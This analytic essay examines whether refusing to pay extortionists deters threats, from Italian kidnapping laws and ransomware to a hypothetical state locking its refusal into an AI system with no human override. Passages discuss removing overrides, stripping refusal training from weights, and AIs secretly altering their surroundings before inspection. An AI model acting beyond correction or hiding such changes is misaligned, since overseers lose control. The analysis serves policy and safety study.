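Barbieri and Mete consider it highly likely that other ransoms were still paid, and the state may have been involved. Officials had a history of paying informers and intermediaries, and their undercover contacts with the gangs seem to have continued while government spokesmen said these were forbidden. Nobody can say how much public money was paid, because the state is unlikely to release records of its covert funds.

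Critics feared that the law would merely change the crime. One of them recalled in VareseNews (2007) having predicted a rise in very short kidnappings that families would not report. If that happened, the official figures exaggerate the decline, though Barbieri and Mete believe that families reported almost all kidnappings. Vannini, Detotto and McCannon conclude in *Ransom Kidnapping* that limiting a family's ability to pay makes kidnapping less frequent, but may have unintended effects on the length of captivity and the number of hostages who die. Their conclusion is more favourable to the law than Barbieri and Mete's account. The Italian totals cannot show which is right because so much else changed at the same time.

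### Ransomware: fewer payments without fewer attacks

Ransomware provides many more cases, and its victims now pay far less often. Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to ransomware, reported that about 85% of those it dealt with paid in early 2019, compared with 23% in the third quarter of 2025. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that total payments fell from $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024.

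Attacks did not fall along with payments. In 2024, gangs named more victims on their leak sites, where they publish stolen data, than in any earlier year. These counts can exaggerate an increase in attacks when fewer victims pay, because gangs mainly use the sites to expose those who refuse. If the share of victims who pay falls from 50% to 25% while the number of attacks stays the same, the number who refuse rises by half. Even allowing for this, the counts give no sign that attacks have fallen as sharply as the payment rate.

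Extortion can remain profitable even when most targets refuse to pay. If a quarter of victims pay, attacks are worthwhile on average as long as each refusal costs the gang less than a third of what each payment brings in. Automation makes this condition easier to meet. The payment rate may also have fallen for reasons that have little to do with resolve, such as better backups and growing doubt that criminals delete stolen data after payment.

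Legal bans are closer to a refusal policy. North Carolina in 2021 and Florida in 2022 prohibited state agencies and local governments from paying ransoms. North Carolina also forbids them to communicate with the attackers. These laws are public, but they did not deter every gang. In 2024 the RansomHub gang stole data from Florida's health department and published it after the state did not pay. One case cannot show whether a ban reduces the total number of attacks. A convincing test would have to compare public bodies in these states with similar ones elsewhere and account for unreported attacks.

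Other governments have made narrower or later commitments. In 2023, members of the Counter Ransomware Initiative, an international group of about 50, pledged that institutions under their national governments should not pay ransoms. The pledge is not legally binding and leaves private companies free to pay. In July 2025 the British government announced plans to ban payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, which requires legislation. Other businesses would have to notify the government before paying.

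Rules that cover only some victims could repeat what happened in Argentina, with gangs turning to companies that can still pay. They could also fail, as national policies may against kidnappers, because a gang that scans the internet for weak systems may break in before it finds out whether its victim is allowed to pay. By then it has done much of the work, and publishing the stolen data takes little more effort.

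### Threats between states

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (2011), by the political scientist Todd Sechser, presents the most relevant dataset of states threatening each other. It contains 210 cases in which a state demanded that another change its behaviour and threatened military force. The threatening states got what they demanded in roughly 40% of cases, and targets often resisted even when they faced a much stronger opponent.

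Sechser's *Goliath's Curse* (2010) offers an explanation for this. A strong state can easily return with another demand, so its target has more to fear from looking weak. The strong state could compensate the target by asking for less or offering something in return, but it does not know how much the target values its reputation, so it may demand too much and be refused.

In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded territory from Finland, and Finnish leaders worried that giving it up would invite further demands. Finland refused, the Soviet Union invaded, and Finland eventually lost more land than the Soviet Union had first demanded. Unlike State A, the Soviet Union could take what it wanted by force, and a refusal policy does little to deter that.

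Sechser's success rate is also weak evidence of how many threats a firm policy prevents. The dataset contains only threats that states made, so it omits cases in which a state's reputation for refusing persuaded a rival not to threaten it. The recorded threats may be those in which the threatener expected the target to yield, or cared enough about the demand to fight for it. The data show that governments can refuse serious threats without a machine to hold them to it, but not that a publicly declared policy of always refusing would protect a government.

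### What carries over to State B

State A should understand B's policy better than most kidnappers understood the American one, because A has diplomats and intelligence services and chooses B as its target before making a demand. A national policy is therefore more likely to influence A than to influence a gang that seizes whichever foreigner it finds. This advantage could shrink if A used automated tools to break into many countries' systems and decided only later which governments to threaten. B would also have to avoid the American mistake of adding so many exceptions that outsiders cannot follow the rule.

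B might never face enough threats to build a reputation for refusing. Ransomware gangs can observe thousands of responses, and kidnappers can at least learn from earlier cases, but few governments face repeated threats to a national power grid. If automation made such threats easy to make and frequent, B could build a record, but each refusal might bring serious harm. Data on minor attacks would also be a poor guide to how a government would respond to major ones, because one that refuses to pay for stolen files might still yield to save its hospitals.

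States can also pay extortionists in secret. B could hardly hide the surrender of an island, but it could quietly share intelligence, drop a sanctions case or send money through an ally. Italy's law blocked the most obvious source of ransom money, yet some families found other ways to pay, and parts of the state may have helped them. If an AI system controlled only B's official response to a threat, B's ministers could likewise try to pay in other ways. The commitment would deter A only if A believed that these routes were closed too.

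The largest difference is the size of the harm. A government that refuses to pay kidnappers usually puts a few people at risk, while State B would risk electricity for its whole population. That makes a mistaken refusal far more damaging and a promise to refuse harder to believe. The United States broke its own rule to recover a small number of hostages, so State A would have good reason to doubt an ordinary promise from B's government with a national power grid at stake.

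## Locking the refusal into an AI system and proving it to a rival

State B could try to overcome State A's doubts by taking the decision away from its own ministers. B would need to take five steps: write a rule, give an AI system control over the acts by which the state could yield, remove the government's power to override the system, let A verify all this, and announce it before A makes a threat. If any step is incomplete, the others will not deter A. For example, an AI that controls the treasury will not deter A if a minister can switch it off, or if A suspects that one can.

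### Writing the rule and removing the override

The rule has to separate extortion from warnings, trade and punishment. If it covers only open extortion, A will disguise its threat, for example as a penalty for a broken treaty. But a rule that covers anything that looks like pressure may lead the system to block a fair settlement, such as compensation that B owes.

B could avoid judging motives by having the rule forbid specific acts, such as any transfer to A above a fixed sum. Outsiders can check such a rule easily, but it would also stop B from buying A's gas. The more ordinary business B wants to keep with A, the more it needs a system that can interpret what A says, and outsiders will find that system harder to predict. Whether current models can recognise threats reliably is an empirical question.

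The system may also fail to follow the rule B intended. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theory of AI agents that act on someone's behalf, points out that the agent may internalise something other than what its principal meant, and that the principal cannot directly observe the agent's internal state. It also defines a mandate as something the principal can revoke, whereas B needs one that it cannot revoke.

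Research on games gives some evidence that delegation helps people keep to a plan. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) concludes that handing a decision to an autonomous agent seems to work as a commitment, because participants cannot change course mid-game in an emotional reaction to others. It adds that delegation may encourage selfishness and cheating. But a government has many ways to bypass its agent, which players in an experiment cannot do.

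The Soviet Union built the best-known precedent, a Cold War system called Dead Hand or Perimeter. According to the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz in *Delegating Destruction* (2026), it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had no working link to the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-level officer in a bunker, so a person still made the last decision. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that even a fully automatic system would need people to design it, switch it on and perhaps refrain from overriding it.

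B could go further than the Soviet Union by destroying the administrators' passwords and sealing the hardware so that tampering erases the keys needed for payments. Ministers who broke into the machine would then be unable to pay A or anyone else from those accounts, so a simple fault could stop pensions and salaries.

Finally, B has to tell A about its commitment before A has bound itself to attack. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay on how advanced AI systems might bind themselves, Leskelä finds it inexplicable that the Soviet Union told outsiders so little about its automatic retaliation system.

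### What the system would have to control

What the AI must control depends on what A demands.

| A's demand | What the AI would have to control | How the government could still yield |
|---|---|---|
| A payment | The approvals or keys needed to move money from state accounts | Use covert funds, or ask an ally or a state-owned company to pay |
| Release of data | The only decryption key and every route out of the archive | Hand over a forgotten copy, or send an official who knows the contents |
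| Withdrawal of troops | Orders, transport, supplies and, in effect, the commanders' obedience | Order the troops home by telephone |
| A change of law | The legislature's votes, or the courts and officials who apply its laws | Pass the law anyway, after repealing the AI's mandate if necessary |

A veto is feasible for payments and data because a machine can withhold something the government needs. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes one way to build such a veto, designed for agreements that involve AI agents. The parties specify the conditions that must always hold and provide models of what each of the agent's tools can do. Before the agent can make a payment or send a document, it must supply a mathematical proof that the action respects the contract. A program checks the proof, and the action runs only if the proof is valid. The paper argues for this design on the grounds that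 written instructions cannot force an agent to comply and training only makes compliance more likely.

B's treasury could use a similar check, for example to block every payment to a recipient that was not on an approved list before the crisis. A proof can cover facts such as the recipient and the amount, but it can hardly show that a payment was not a response to extortion. B would also have to put its officials' payments through the check, since they are the most likely to give in. Even then, the check would cover only the accounts connected to it, the same weakness that Italy's freeze on family assets had.

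Data is easier to lock up if B has encrypted it from the start and only the AI holds the key. But few governments keep important files in one place, and the AI's veto is useless once someone has copied them.

A veto is weak against the other two demands because the government can carry them out without the AI. Soldiers can withdraw without its approval. The AI could delay them by refusing to schedule transport, but to stop them it would need power over the armed forces, which is far more dangerous than a veto on bank transfers. If A demands a change of law, a legislature that can pass it can usually repeal the AI's mandate too. A constitution could require a referendum first, but A could then set a later deadline.

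In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They note that the locks that prevent anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation restrain individuals but not the military as a whole. Similarly, a payment veto could stop one frightened minister from paying but would be unlikely to stop a whole government that had decided to yield and could send engineers to replace the machine.

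A chooses the demand, so it can ask for whatever the machine does not control. If B locks its treasury, for example, A can demand an island instead. The veto is weakest if the disputed asset in the worked example is territory, because B would yield by withdrawing its troops and officials and perhaps changing its law.

### What a rival could verify

Leskelä describes several ways AI systems could make commitments credible: transparent designs, a central arbitrator, networks of trust, automatic mechanisms, delegation to agents with different incentives, and repeated dealings backed by reputation or punishment. The essay is about AI systems dealing with one another, but most of the difficulties it describes would also arise between states.

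One form of transparency comes from a branch of game theory called program equilibrium, in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other's source code before acting. Suppose B's program always refuses, and A's program threatens only if B's code shows that B would pay. A's program reads B's code and makes no threat, so A does not have to take B's refusal on trust. This does not protect B if A submits a program that threatens and attacks regardless of B's code.

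Leskelä doubts that this approach suits modern AI, which developers train instead of writing line by line. A trained model's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that training has adjusted, and an inspector cannot read them as a set of rules. Leskelä compares the problem to biology, where researchers have mapped the 302 neurons of a roundworm but still mostly cannot explain how they work together.

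A could test the model on simulated threats instead, but each test would help A find wording that gets past the model's refusal. Passing the tests also wouldn't prove that B will run the same model in a crisis. Patell and Guest note that anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes the model refuse certain requests. They discuss chips that could enforce limits on an AI system, but cite an estimate that the technology might take several years to develop.

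Proving that no other route exists is harder still. In Patell and Guest's case, rivals would have to believe both that the AI systems they know about are safe and that there are no secret ones. Similarly, A would have to rule out a spare key, a second payment system and a hidden override. Leskelä warns that even a close inspection of an AI might miss changes it had secretly made to its surroundings beforehand. B could likewise open its computer centre to inspectors while keeping a manual payment terminal in another building.

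A has good reason to suspect an override, because any sensible government would want one. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) discusses the same problem for states that claim to have automated their nuclear weapons. Leaders dislike giving up control, and if the claim alone brings an advantage, they may bluff to avoid the risks of a real system. They are also unlikely to share the source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. Schwartz and Horowitz think that intelligence reports, public statements and a record of truthful claims could make the claim more believable.

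A does not need complete proof. Suppose A has to believe four things: that the system follows the published rule, that the rule covers every way of yielding, that nobody can override the system and that B will not repeal its mandate in time. If A is 95% sure of each, and its doubts are independent, it is about 81% sure that all four are true. Even if B would yield whenever one was false, the chance of yielding would be 19%, which is below the 23% at which a threat becomes worthwhile for a demand worth 10. If A is only 90% sure of each, the chance of yielding rises to 34% and A makes the threat. If A can demand something worth 30, it has to be almost 98% sure of each before it holds back.

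To protect secrecy, a neutral state or an international agency could examine the system and tell A only whether it passed. Leskelä suggests that agents that cannot assess each other might rely on a third agent they both trust, or set up a central arbitrator. But an arbitrator might need to be far more capable than the systems it judges, which would be expensive. An ordinary inspection agency would understand the system's weights no better than A does.

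A might also refuse to inspect B's system. Leskelä argues that a threatener may struggle to prove its commitment because the target doesn't want to go through a burdensome verification process. A could use the same tactic against B. Once B's system is running, A benefits from knowing about it, because A loses 3 if it makes a threat that is bound to fail. But A would rather B had no such system, and by refusing in advance to inspect it, A may persuade B that building it is pointless.

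B could also add a material penalty. Patell and Guest consider having the state place assets with an independent third party, which would keep them if the state broke its commitment. In the example, B would have to deposit more than 30. A secret concession might still go unpunished, because B would lose the deposit only if the third party discovered that it had yielded.

Changing the decision-maker's incentives does not avoid these problems. A company can make its manager responsible for staying in a market regardless of profit, so that the manager responds more firmly to a new competitor than the owners would. But Leskelä notes that the competitor has to believe the owners will not change those incentives. Leskelä also doubts the value of a record of kept promises, because an agent has reason to keep its word when the stakes are low, even if it would not do so when they are high.

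### Experiments on automated threats

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a threat more believable. In their three experiments, British participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Russia's president threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version he decides whether to launch, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning system detects such an attack.

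The first experiment, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the public. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russia using nuclear weapons 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read the other version. They were also more reluctant to defy Russia, with 20% strongly opposed to using missiles or aircraft, compared with 10.9% of the other group.

The wording may have exaggerated the effect. Participants read that a computer, rather than the president, would make the final decision, although a real system might well have an override. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that statement for their second experiment, with about 1,060 members of the public in February 2024. The automated threat was still more credible, but the difference in willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

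The third experiment, in October 2024, used the revised wording with 117 Members of Parliament, who each saw the threat with and without automation, in random order. Automation did not make the threat significantly more credible to them. *Out of the Loop* (2025), an earlier version of the study, puts their average estimate of the chance of nuclear use at 38.5% without automation and 39.1% with it, and the published version reports about 39% for both. Even so, the MPs were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat, a result that would arise by chance about 2% of the time if automation made no difference.

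Schwartz and Horowitz offer two possible explanations. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters if the threat was unprecedented. The experiment did not test either explanation.

These results are more encouraging for State A than for State B, because they concern automated threats, not automated refusals. The MPs had to consider nuclear war, whereas A would lose only 3 by carrying out its threat against a B that cannot yield, so A has much less reason to hold back for fear of a catastrophe. All the participants also read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed the Russian order, which removed most of the doubt that B would have to overcome.

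In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz suggested that targets could weaken nuclear threats by having their leaders publicly declare that they will not back down. They left this idea for future research, and it involved no automation, so their experiments provide no direct evidence that B's system would deter A.

### Automating the signal instead of the refusal

B could use automation without giving up its ability to yield. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) models a defender that does not yet know how much it will care about a future dispute. The defender commits in advance to a rule for showing its resolve through costly actions, such as putting forces on alert. When a dispute arises, it learns how resolved it is and acts as the rule requires. The challenger sees the action and decides whether to attack, and the defender remains free to fight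 or back down.

The rule makes signalling cheaper. Normally a resolved state has to spend so much that an unresolved one would not copy it. Suppose that looking resolved would prevent 60% of attempts to take something worth 10 to B. An unresolved B would gain 6 on average from looking resolved, so a resolved B would have to spend about 6 to set itself apart. If B has already bound itself to signal truthfully, the smallest visible expense is enough. When B is more likely than not to be resolved, under the cheapest rule it spends money only when it is unresolved, because that happens less often.

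Sawada and colleagues propose enforcing such a rule through laws and automated algorithms. The American DEFCON system, which links levels of threat to planned military measures, already has some of the necessary features. During the Cuban missile crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told colleagues that the Soviet Union would treat any lowering of the alert as a sign. An algorithm could assess the state's resolve and issue warnings that set off costly measures, or even use up ammunition without hurting anyone.

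This design would not solve B's problem in the worked example. Once B believes A's threat, it prefers to yield, so an honest signal would only reveal that preference. The design suits a state that would sometimes choose to refuse. It also assumes that the challenger can observe the rule and that the defender will follow it, so B would still have to prove that nobody was tampering with the algorithm.

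The model also helps explain when binding the final decision is worthwhile. If a defender can set a large enough penalty for backing down, it does better on average than with even the cheapest signals. But when some challengers will attack regardless, this can lead to more wars, because a defender that would have given in now has to fight. Penalties that are too small can also lead to more wars, because they leave room for bluffing, so the challenger sometimes tests a defender that turns out to be resolved. B could face a similar danger if it had removed the override but A thought that one probably remained.

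### The price of irrevocability

In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported an American nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and did not report it to his superiors. Schwartz and Horowitz use this case to show that automation could remove human judgment. They also cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped huge sums off the American stock market within minutes, as an example of computers acting too fast for people to correct them.

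B's system could make a less dramatic mistake. Suppose a neighbour warns that it will disconnect a shared power line unless B pays to repair a fault that endangers both networks. The neighbour is protecting itself, but the system might classify the warning as extortion and block the payment, and B would lose the line over a bill it was willing to pay. Leskelä doubts that a mechanism simple enough for outsiders to verify could also be precise enough to handle such cases.

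The rule may also become a bad one as circumstances change. With a harm of 40, refusal has to prevent more than three quarters of threats to be worthwhile. If B comes to depend so heavily on its grid that an attack would cause a harm of 400, refusal has to prevent more than 97.5% of them. A government could reconsider its policy as the harm grew, but an irrevocable system would keep refusing.

A might also hack the system to approve its own payment or make the system accept a disguised demand. *Out of the Loop* cites war games in which many players who had a way into their opponent's nuclear command system chose to use it. There is also a risk from inside the country, because whoever writes or updates the definition of extortion decides what future governments may not do. A ruling party could word it to cover a strike by public workers or a demand from a region that wants independence.

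Patell and Guest raise a related objection to locking in how AI systems behave. The same technology could preserve badly chosen or malicious principles, and many people consider the ability to modify an AI's goals necessary for preventing accidents. B would give up that ability in order to deal with a threat that might never come.

An irrevocable policy also takes a life-and-death decision away from elected leaders. Voters might support the policy in peacetime but want to change it once hospitals were about to lose power. They could elect a new government, but it would have no more control over the system than the old one. Patell and Guest point out that changes of leadership make a state's promises less credible to its rivals. B can reassure A on this point only by limiting what its own voters can change.

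B could let its parliament suspend the system in an emergency, but A would know about that clause too. Such exceptions can weaken a rule. Patell and Guest explain that under American law the president normally has to inform the congressional intelligence committees before a covert action begins, but in "extraordinary circumstances" may instead inform only a small group of congressional leaders. The loss of a national power grid would count as an emergency under almost any definition, so B's parliament could suspend the system in the very situation B built it for.

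## When the threatener is bound as well

State A can lock in its threat the same way State B locks in its refusal. Suppose A's system will disable B's power grid at a deadline unless B hands over the asset, B's system will never hand it over, and neither government can override its own system. At the deadline, A's system disables the grid, leaving A at −3 and B at −40. This outcome is called a collision because the target is bound to refuse and the threatener is bound to carry out its threat.

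B would have been better off giving up anything worth less than 40 than with this outcome, and A would have been better off even paying B 2 to be released from its threat. Neither deal is possible once both systems are running, because B's system blocks every concession and A's system accepts only the asset.

### Who binds itself first and who can see it

Whether the two states end up with incompatible commitments depends on which one binds itself first and what the other knows at that point. The table assumes that a state that learns of the other's commitment before binding itself chooses its best response.

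| What each state knows | What happens | Payoff to A | Payoff to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sees B's refusal before binding itself | A makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| B sees A's commitment before binding itself | B stays free to yield, and yields | 10 | −10 |
| Neither can see the other's commitment | If A threatens, the result depends on whether B has bound itself | 10 or −3 | −10 or −40 |
| Each binds itself before news of the other arrives | Collision | −3 | −40 |

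In the first two cases, the state that binds itself first gets its way because the other sees the commitment and adapts. Either state gains 10 by committing first, since A gets 10 instead of 0 and B gets 0 instead of −10.

In the third case, B's system is secret, or A cannot tell whether it is real, so A has to go by its general impression of B. Binding itself in this case never helps B, and leaves B 30 worse off if A makes the threat. B should therefore switch its system on only if it expects A to find out about it and believe it is real.

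In the last case, both commitments are public and completely believable, but each government learns of the other's only after making its own. For example, A and B might each activate their systems on a Monday and announce them on the Tuesday. Both governments would then know exactly what was going to happen, but neither could prevent it.

As with the risk that A misjudges B, refusal is still the better policy for B if the chance that the news arrives too late is below a quarter.

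### What A gains by committing to the threat

A can learn B's policy before binding itself. A responsive threatener first finds out whether B would yield, and only then sets up a system that carries out the threat automatically. An unresponsive threatener binds itself without checking. The table gives A's payoff from each approach.

| B's policy | A stays free until it knows that B will yield | A binds itself to threaten regardless |
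|---|---|---|
| Always yield | 10 | 10 |
| Always refuse | 0 | −3 |
| Refuse, unless A has already bound itself | 0 | 10 |

Binding itself early gains A nothing extra if B always yields, and leaves it 3 worse off if B always refuses. A benefits only in the third row, where B yields because it sees the commitment. Making that exception seems sensible for B, since it saves B 30 whenever the threatener cannot stop. But it also lets A get B to yield by binding itself first, which is the best argument for making a refusal policy unconditional.

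The threatener has some reason to hope that the state will make an exception, even an unwritten one. In Schwartz and Horowitz's experiment, for instance, British MPs were less willing to defy an automated nuclear threat than a non-automated one.

### How many unresponsive threateners B can tolerate

Some threateners will bind themselves anyway, because they misjudge B, want to frighten other targets or never looked at B's policy. Let u be the share of potential threateners that are unresponsive, and suppose that all of them, responsive or not, would threaten a target that yields. A yielding B then loses 10 to each. If B refuses, the responsive ones leave it alone and the unresponsive ones attack, so it loses 40u on average. Refusal is worthwhile only if

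40u < 10, or equivalently u < 25%.

Unresponsive threateners and those who learn of B's policy too late both attack, so refusing is better than yielding only if the two groups together are small enough. Suppose 10% of threateners are unresponsive, and 90% of the others learn of the policy in time. Then 19% of all threateners attack, and B loses 7.6 on average, which is better than yielding. If only 80% of the others learn in time, 28% attack and the average loss rises to 11.2, so B would have done better to yield.

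The 25% limit depends on how much B would lose under a policy of yielding. If threateners would demand something worth 30 from a target they knew would yield, B would still do better by refusing with up to 75% of them unresponsive. If instead half of the responsive threateners would not threaten B even if it had that policy, perhaps because they feared retaliation, B would lose less by yielding, and the limit would fall to one in seven, or about 14%.

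Nobody has measured u for states, and it probably isn't fixed. It depends partly on how hard it is to check a target's policy. Suppose half of all targets always refuse. A threatener that doesn't check wastes 3 on half its targets, or 1.5 per target on average, so it gains from checking only if the check costs less than 1.5. If AI cut the cost of an attack to 0.5, that limit would fall to 0.25. Cheaper attacks could therefore produce more threateners that don't check, so B has a strong interest in making its policy easy to check.

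### Incompatible demands in bargaining

Economists have studied collisions mainly in bargaining over money, where the damage is a strike or a failed deal. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta 2011) credits the economist Vincent Crawford (1982) with the first formal model of Schelling's idea of precommitment. In Crawford's model, two bargainers simultaneously demand shares of a fixed sum. If the demands exceed the sum, each bargainer can stick to its demand or back down and accept what the other offers. If both stick, the deal fails. Backing down has a cost, but each bargainer learns its own cost only after making its demand, and never learns the other's.

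Crawford found that fully rational bargainers can end in deadlock, and that some risk of deadlock is unavoidable when backing down is unlikely to be very damaging. Each bargainer expects the other to be able to back down, so both are tempted to demand more. Occasionally both then discover that they cannot back down.

Dutta illustrates this with a simpler version, in which backing down carries either no penalty or one too large to accept. If each side has a probability q of facing the large penalty, there is always an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side would gain by changing alone) in which deadlock occurs with probability q². If q is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of deadlock.

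Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, removed the private information. Each negotiator can pay a small amount to attempt a commitment, which succeeds with a known probability q. In the model's only reasonable outcome, both try to commit to claiming everything, and conflict occurs when both succeed, which has probability q². A quarter of negotiations therefore end in conflict if half of all attempts succeed, and 81% do if 90% of attempts succeed.

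If commitments never fail, however, there are three possible outcomes. In two, one side takes everything, and in the third, conflict is very likely. An earlier version of the paper, *Disagreement and Authority* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2007), concluded that the only alternative to costly conflict was a strongly unequal relationship in which one party has authority over the other. For A and B, the equivalent would be an understanding about which of them gets to commit.

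These models probably overstate how eager B would be to bind itself. In them, a negotiator facing someone who has irrevocably claimed the whole sum gets nothing whether they concede or fight, so they lose nothing by being locked in too. But B would lose 10 by conceding and 40 in a collision. A's position is closer to that of the negotiator in the models, because a collision leaves A only 3 worse off than keeping quiet.

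Dutta challenges the conclusion that conflict is unavoidable. He lets the cost of backing down take any value in a range, and both sides learn the costs almost exactly before they decide whether to back down. Deadlock then disappears if both sides face the same cost, or if their costs are independent and tend to be high. A greedy demand now has an extra drawback, because it leaves the opponent so little that the opponent would rather stick to its own demand than bear the cost of backing down. Each side therefore does better by asking for less.

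One of Dutta's examples is a dispute in India in which the campaigner Anna Hazare and the government made incompatible demands about an anti-corruption bill. Neither knew at first how the public would react. Opinion polls and rallies then showed that Hazare had enormous support and would lose much credibility by retreating. The government, which had less to lose, backed down.

In Dutta's model, A has a reason to make a modest demand because B can concede it more easily. A system that refuses demands of every size would remove that reason, and would work much more like the fixed devices in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model. It would also give B's government no time to see how damaging a retreat would be and change its mind.

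People in a laboratory experiment did better than the more pessimistic models predict. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) gave pairs of participants 12 euros to divide. One participant proposed a split and the other set the least she would accept. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder could first bind herself to a minimum, which the proposer then saw. In another, both could bind themselves at the same time.

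In theory, the responder should insist on 10 euros in both versions. The proposer should not bind herself, because she can wait and fit her offer to the responder's commitment. A responsive State A likewise loses nothing by waiting to see what B has done. In practice, responders mostly committed to about half of the money, and so did proposers, although they had nothing to gain by it. In the later rounds, almost every pair reached a deal in both versions, while some pairs in the ordinary game without commitments still failed to reach one.

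The participants avoided collisions because they had the same idea of a fair split. An extortionate demand has no obvious halfway point, since B thinks A is entitled to nothing. The participants also stood to lose only a few euros in a collision.

Chlaß and Miettinen also describe a study by Chen and colleagues (2024) in which both proposers and responders could commit. Responders made much the same commitments whether or not they knew the proposer's commitment. If governments are equally slow to adapt, an early commitment by A would win fewer concessions and cause more collisions than the theory predicts.

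### Commitment races

If being first is worth 10, each state has a reason to hurry. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecasting researcher, describes the danger in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who might give in, and cowards because they give in to credible threats. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely dictate what the others do.

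Kokotajlo's argument depends on the order in which agents learn about each other, not on clock time. An agent that commits before learning about its rival cannot be swayed by what the rival has done. All the agents would benefit from learning more before committing, but each gains by committing while it still knows little, so they may bind themselves to badly chosen rules.

The worked example shows how strongly each state is tempted to commit without checking whether the other already has. Suppose A thinks there is a 20% chance that B has already bound itself. If A commits without checking, it risks losing 3 in a collision, an average loss of 0.6. If A checks first, it avoids that loss but gives B time to bind itself, in which case A would not collect the 10 it hoped for. A therefore does better to commit without checking if the delay would raise the chance that B binds itself by more than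 6 percentage points.

Rushing is much riskier for B. If B thinks there is a 20% chance that A has already bound itself, committing without checking risks an extra loss of 30, or 6 on average. If B waits and A commits in the meantime, B loses 10. B should therefore rush only if waiting would raise the chance of A committing by more than 60 percentage points. The state that suffers less in a collision has the stronger reason to hurry, and in extortion that is usually the threatener.

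Commitments can collide even when neither side is an extortionist. Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AI systems that each decide early on to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One judges fairness by the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Each regards a demand for more than its own standard allows as bullying. Years later they meet, disagree about what is fair and end up in an all-out war that neither can call off.

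States could make the same mistake. A might believe that B owes it the asset under an old treaty, and program its system to punish B for keeping it. B's system would classify the demand as extortion and refuse. Each government would think its own system was purely defensive.

Yudkowsky, who helped develop functional decision theory, doubts that competent agents would get into such races, which he thinks occur only between agents that respond foolishly to someone who appears committed. In his example, two people are dividing $10, and one insists on $6 and will otherwise leave both with nothing. Yudkowsky regards $5 as fair, so he would accept with a probability slightly below five sixths. The other person would then get slightly less than $5 on average, so they would gain nothing by insisting on more than a fair share. Committing earlier would not help them either, because Yudkowsky's answer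 does not depend on who committed first.

A sound policy for State B therefore gives no special treatment to a threatener that has bound itself in order to exploit B. The third row of the table on A's payoffs then never applies, so A has no reason to bind itself.

Kokotajlo largely agrees that agents worth calling rational would cope, but he doubts whether the AI systems people build will be rational in this sense. Experts asked for a theory of rationality would usually supply a standard one, under which an agent gives in to a credible commitment. Developers might build that theory in, or a system might pick it up early in training, when it works well enough because few other agents are involved. By the time the system could adopt a better theory, it might already have made commitments it could not undo.

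He has also considered giving an agent a firm rule against being exploited and a classifier that flags exploitation. This is close to what B would build and has the same weaknesses, since it might miss a disguised demand or block a useful deal. He thinks the rule could be more trouble than it is worth if enough of the agents one meets are already committed to doing harm, which is the same condition as the limit on u.

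A further objection is that A need not be foolish to end up in a collision, since binding itself may look like a good gamble beforehand. Suppose A is 70% sure that B reasons as Yudkowsky recommends, and expects B to yield if it doesn't. A then sees a 30% chance that B yields, which is above its threshold of 23%, so it would still make the commitment, and seven times out of ten B would lose its grid. B's sound reasoning prevents this only if A is confident in advance that B will reason that way.

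No consensus has emerged on how to escape the commitment race. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an online essay from April 2025 about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that there is no real time pressure, because an agent is at a disadvantage only if it learns of its rival's commitment before making its own. The agent can therefore avoid finding out what its rival has committed to, think for as long as it likes and then commit. If both sides do this, each knows that its commitment will not influence the other's, and both have a reason to commit to something moderate.

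Within days, the essay's author reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception and yield to any rival that had bound itself without knowing about the exception. This seems harmless, because such a rival cannot have bound itself in order to exploit the exception. It would save B 30 each time it met one. But threateners that commit in ignorance would then win, and the race would start again. One reply to the essay suggests treating all immovable rivals with suspicion, since some will have hidden why they became immovable. B would have the same difficulty, because it could hardly verify what A's designers knew when they wrote the program.

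The essay's first proposal is also hard to apply to states. B can tell its officials not to look at A's plans, but that does not protect the grid if A has already bound itself.

### How AI affects the race

Kokotajlo gives several reasons to expect more trouble from AI than from people. People find it hard to bind themselves. As a toddler, a friend of his threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but she had no way to bind herself to do it. An AI system could commit itself to something devastating by changing its code, and might more easily convince others that it was committed. Some AI systems might also be harder to retaliate against and have less reason to care about their reputation. These last two reasons apply less to State A, which has territory to defend and neighbours it will deal with again. But Kokotajlo adds that brutal threats and destructive fights already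 occur among people, especially where there is no authority over them, as is the case with states.

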